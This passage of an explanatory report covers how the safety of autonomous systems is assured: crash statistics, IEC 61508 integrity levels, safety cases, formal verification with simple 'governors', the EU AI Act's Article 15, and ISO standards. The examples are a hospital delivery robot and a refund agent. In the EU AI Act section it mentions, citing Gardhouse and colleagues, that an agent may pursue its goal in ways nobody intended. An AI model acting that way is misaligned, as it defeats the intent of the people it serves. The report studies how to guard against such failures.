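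These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than human drivers on the same streets. They are weaker evidence about the software now in the cars, because Waymo pools data from all its releases. Showing that one release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash (3 divided by 0.21 per million). Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a release that ran on the whole fleet could cover that distance in weeks. A hospital with one robot can't collect evidence that quickly. Even Waymo collects these miles only after a release is on the road, so it needs other grounds for releasing it.

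### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sets targets for individual safety functions. A safety function is something the system does to prevent harm, such as stopping the hospital robot when a person steps in front of it. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and designers choose one for each function according to how much it has to reduce the risk.

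The standard limits the probability of failure per demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or constant use. The table adds the number of failure-free trials that the rule of three would require to show that a function is within its band or a better one.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
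|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Mixing up the two scales can be dangerous. Suppose a supplier advertises a person detector that fails once in 20,000 demands, which would be SIL 4 on the per-demand scale. If people step in front of the robot ten times an hour, the detector will fail once in 2,000 hours. That is 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, 50 times the limit even for SIL 1.

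Engineers can calculate such rates for relays and sensors from records of how they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard mainly prescribes methods for developing it, with stricter methods at higher levels. The standard also recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on what following the methods for a level proves about the finished system. A SIL 3 label on software is therefore better evidence of how carefully people built it than of how often it will fail.

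### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results, calculations or field records. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires one. The standard lists hazards and sources of doubt that the argument has to address, and it requires the developer to keep checking the argument against experience after release. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of miles. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that process.

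Breaking down a claim can make it testable. The hospital cannot observe three million deliveries, but it might argue as follows:

- The robot stops at the wrong door at most once in 1,000 deliveries.
- When it is at the wrong door, the lock opens anyway at most once in 1,000 times.
- It therefore opens a drawer at the wrong door at most once in a million deliveries.

The hospital can support the claim about navigation with 3,000 clean deliveries and the claim about the lock with 3,000 staged visits to wrong doors. This takes about two months instead of 82 years. Each test leaves a 5% chance of error, so confidence in the combined conclusion is closer to 90% than 95%. The bigger risk is that the staged visits don't resemble the robot's real mistakes. If a decorator accidentally swaps two door markers, the swap may both send the robot to the wrong door and cause the lock to accept it.

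Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend arranging the surroundings so that no single piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. They cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, which at the time did not allow designers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Any safety case may contain a mistake. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that more evidence raises confidence in a claim but can rarely remove all doubt. That remaining doubt can matter more than the claim itself. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure that its argument is sound, and that if it is not, the robot opens the wrong drawer once in 1,000 deliveries. The overall probability per delivery is then

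0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, so a lock that wrongly opened a tenth as often would barely help. The hospital would do better to have an outsider look for holes in the argument.

### Proving a small part correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design or program has a stated property in every case, not just the cases tested. It works best on small, well-defined parts. For example, a drawer may be designed to unlock only if the wheels are still, the door marker matches and the nurse's badge is valid. These conditions have eight possible combinations, and a program can check that the lock opens only when all three are true. A real controller also stores earlier readings, so it has many more states, but a program called a model checker can often search them all.

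Nobody can do the same for an entire large neural network that interprets camera images, partly because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correct interpretation of every image. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, therefore recommends using the strongest methods on the most critical parts. It advises developers never to connect a learned classifier directly to the motors, and to put between them a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse. The safety bag that blocks forbidden commands in a robot is one such governor. For the refund agent, the governor could be the few lines of code that reject any refund above the price of the order.

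Engineers have to design a part that will be formally verified to be small. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers build the system with it in mind. If the code that opens the robot's drawers is scattered through the navigation software, a proof about the lock has to cover the navigation software too.

A proved property may still fail to hold in the real machine. Littlewood and Strigini note that people and proof software both make mistakes, and that a proof applies only to a formal description of the machine. The lock controller could be proved correct, for example, and the drawers could still open in a power cut because the description left out the power supply. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Engineers could have used those figures to judge how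 much confidence a proof deserves.

### What EU law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that only handles a shop's refunds is probably in neither group. The hospital robot might be covered if its software for detecting people counts as a safety component, though this depends on which product rules apply to the robot.

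Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within it or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The Article doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a required number of trials.

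These duties were to apply from August 2026 to systems in the listed areas and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 suits agents poorly. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, and there may be none when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. Consistency is usually measured as variation in accuracy or robustness, so it has the same problems. They consider robustness the most useful of the three ideas, but they say the Act treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults, achieved through redundancy and shutdown mechanisms. An agent with no technical fault may still pursue its goal in a way nobody intended, and a backup copy would probably do the same.

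The criticism is fair about the remedies the Article names, but the Article's wording is broader. It mentions errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that regulators could read it as covering failures among several agents. Article 9 also helps, because it requires providers to keep identifying and managing risks for as long as the system is in use, but it covers only risks that better design or technical information can reasonably reduce. The organisation that uses the agent decides what tools and permissions the agent gets, but has much lighter duties, mainly monitoring and keeping logs.

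### Standards for robots and for AI quality

The factory standard ISO 10218, with its rules on separation distances, excludes robots like the hospital's. The closest match is ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, which include mobile robots that fetch and carry things for people. It requires the maker to assess hazards such as collisions, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot, and it sets reliability levels for safety functions such as the emergency stop. The standard does not cover robots that count as medical devices, so the hospital should find out early whether its robot is one.

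The ISO/IEC 25000 series defines what to evaluate when judging software quality. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 lists nine characteristics, including reliability, security, safety and functional suitability, which is whether the software does the right tasks correctly. ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, adapts an earlier version of the list to AI systems. It adds robustness, defined as maintaining functional correctness under any circumstances, as a part of reliability.

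That definition ties robustness to a function but doesn't specify the disturbance or how much loss is tolerated. Neither document sets a pass mark, so a shop that cites them in a contract has to set its own limit, such as wrong refunds on at most 0.2% of requests, and say how many requests the supplier must test to show that the agent meets that limit.
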